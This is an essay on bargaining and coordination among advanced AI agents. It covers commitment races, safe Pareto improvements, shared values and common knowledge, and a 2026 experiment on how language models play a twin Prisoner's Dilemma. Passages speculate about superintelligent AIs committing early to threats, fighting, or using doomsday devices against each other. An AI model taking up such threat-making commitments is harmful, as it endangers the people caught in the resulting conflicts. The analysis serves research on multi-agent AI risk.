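Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only to agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two players must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing, and one demands $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability just below five sixths. The player demanding $6 then earns a little less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for an even split, so committing to the demand early doesn't help.

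This policy works well when players disagree only slightly about what is fair. Someone who believes that $5.20 is a fair share still gets a deal about 96 percent of the time, whereas two agents who insisted on their exact shares would never reach one. But the policy deters only players who adjust their demands according to what those demands earn. One critic pointed out that the other side may have already committed itself, using the same argument about bargaining power, and may refuse to reconsider for fear of losing that power. Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he couldn't derive it from first principles, and said he was describing what a solution would have to look like.

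*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an artificial superintelligence could protect itself by not simulating other agents until it had made its own commitments. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that a small overlap between two sides' demands need not lead to disaster.

Soto questions the claim that superintelligent agents are bound to find something better than war, arguing that intelligence may help less here than elsewhere because the other side gets smarter too. A program that improves at the board game Go will beat more people, but it will be no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Kokotajlo is more hopeful. He expects advanced AIs to squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and then settle on norms and a stable government, much as people have. He also suggests that an agent can avoid thinking about its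 rivals' commitments until it has learned more about bargaining. He still thinks the risk is high enough to make the problem one of his main priorities.

Agents might also limit the damage from conflict without agreeing on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs could keep their demands but agree that, if these are incompatible, neither will use a doomsday device in the resulting fight. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use such agreements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers might rule them out by mistake. Agents might also want different agreements, or demand more once they know that a fight would do them less harm.

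Much of this applies only to agents whose goals conflict. If two agents want exactly the same outcome, have the same prior and know this about each other, neither can gain by threatening the other or lose by learning the other's plans. Committing early even helps, because the other agent then knows which plan to follow. They can still fail to coordinate if they commit to different plans without hearing from each other, but they have no reason to rush to commit.

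Different priors can bring back the motive to commit first. Suppose two agents both want to save as many lives as possible, and must fund the same project or save nobody. By the first agent's prior, project X would save 100 lives and project Y would save 60. By the second agent's prior, X would save 60 and Y would save 100. Each agent expects 40 more lives to be saved if the other gives way than if it gives way itself, so each has a reason to commit first, although neither is selfish. If both commit to their preferred projects, they save nobody. If they instead tossed a coin to choose the project, they would save an expected 80 lives by either prior.

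### Sharing values without trusting each other

Ngo argues in *Distributed vs centralized agents* that agents can share values without trusting each other. His example is a country whose citizens all hate their dictator but can't act together to remove him. Dai objected that these citizens don't really share values, because most of them would like someone else to take the risk. The goal "I want the dictator gone, and I want to survive" is indexical, since "I" refers to a different person for each citizen. By shared values, Dai meant something more like two AIs with the same prior and the same utility function over histories of the world.

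Ngo accepted that real citizens are only a rough example, but said that a dictatorship could in principle survive even if all its citizens had the same selfless values. Suppose a revolt succeeds if at least 60 of 100 citizens join it, and if fewer join, the dictator kills those who did. Even a selfless citizen who expects hardly anyone else to join will stay home, because joining would only add one more death. If everyone expects this, everyone stays home. To escape, they need common knowledge that they will revolt, which means that each knows the others will join, knows that the others know this, and so on. A public announcement can create common knowledge, but separate private conversations may not.

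Agents may also share a goal without being sure that they do. Suppose two agents each have $100 to spend on the hospital, and each agent's money would do twice as much good if the other spent it. If they exchange, the hospital gets $400 worth of good instead of $200. But if one agent thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that the other cares about the hospital, it expects just $80 worth of good from handing its money over, so it keeps the $100. If both think this way, they behave like players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though they want the same thing.

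Agents can deal with mistrust by appointing a leader, though an enemy might then impersonate or corrupt that leader. Ngo prefers what he calls procedural values, such as a commitment to honesty regardless of an agent's goals. These can also help agents with different goals. In some small towns, people sell goods from unattended stalls and trust customers to leave money in a box. Dai thinks ordinary self-interest explains most of this, because stealing a cheap item isn't worth even a small risk to a customer's reputation. Ngo and Dai may both be right about these towns, but self-interest can't explain why someone would pay if they were sure nobody would ever find out.

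Dai's claim that shared values make coordination much easier seems right, as long as the agents can verify that they share them. If they can't, a promise to be honest doesn't help much, since an agent with other goals could make the same promise.

### Reasoning alike while wanting different things

The players in a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma reason the same way, but each wants points for itself. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

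| | Each wants its own points | Both want the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| The players reason independently | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| The players are exact copies | CDT agents defect, EDT and FDT agents cooperate | Both cooperate |

If both players want the highest combined score, cooperating adds a point to the total whatever the other player does, so even agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT) cooperate, whether or not they reason alike. If each player wants only to maximize its own score, the only possible reason to cooperate is that the two reason similarly, and not every decision theory counts that as a reason.

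Two companies that use the same AI model to negotiate with each other are in much the same position, because the model reasons the same way for both but works for different clients. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond when they learn that another player thinks like them. They gave nine models the Prisoner's Dilemma above, to be played once, and told each how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. In the prompt, they defined similarity as how alike the two agents' reasoning is about the same strategic problem, and stated that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points. Each model answered ten times at each level.

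When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The percentages affected the models in very different ways.

| Model | What it did as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating, starting somewhere between 60 and 80 percent |
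| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every level, including 100 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most often, 70 percent of the time, at 80 percent similarity, and never at 100 percent |
| GPT-4o | Chose more or less at random throughout, cooperating slightly more often as similarity rose |

Many of the models treated the percentage as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed the other player would defect otherwise. If that chance is *s*, cooperating is worth 2*s* points and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above one half. With its reasoning set to high, Gemini switched between defecting and cooperating at almost exactly this point. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned more like a CDT agent. It argued that defecting is better whatever the other player does, and that a player who thinks the same way will reach the same conclusion.

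The models' written reasoning suggests that the ones that cooperated mainly wanted more points for themselves. They seldom mentioned the players' combined total. The experiment is therefore evidence about agents that reason alike but want different things. It doesn't show whether models with the same goal would choose the same policy. It also doesn't test updatelessness, because the models learned nothing that ruled out a possible world where their choice mattered.

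Whether the similarity was real also had little effect on the models' choices. In a second set of trials, Kundu and colleagues told five of them which test had supposedly produced the percentage. The tests ranged from questions about Newcomb's problem to random coin tosses, which reveal nothing about how anyone reasons. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high percentages even when these came from coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly did not respond to the coin-toss percentages, though both still sometimes cooperated when the percentage reached 100. Neither CDT nor EDT supports cooperating because of a coin-toss percentage, since it is no evidence of what the other player will do.

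The team then measured how often the five models actually gave the same answers, and had the same players play the same game with two sets of these scores. With scores from moral questions, the players averaged 1.73 points, fairly close to the 2 they would get by always cooperating. With scores from a very hard exam on which the models' answers differed widely, the average fell to 1.02, and nearly all the players defected.
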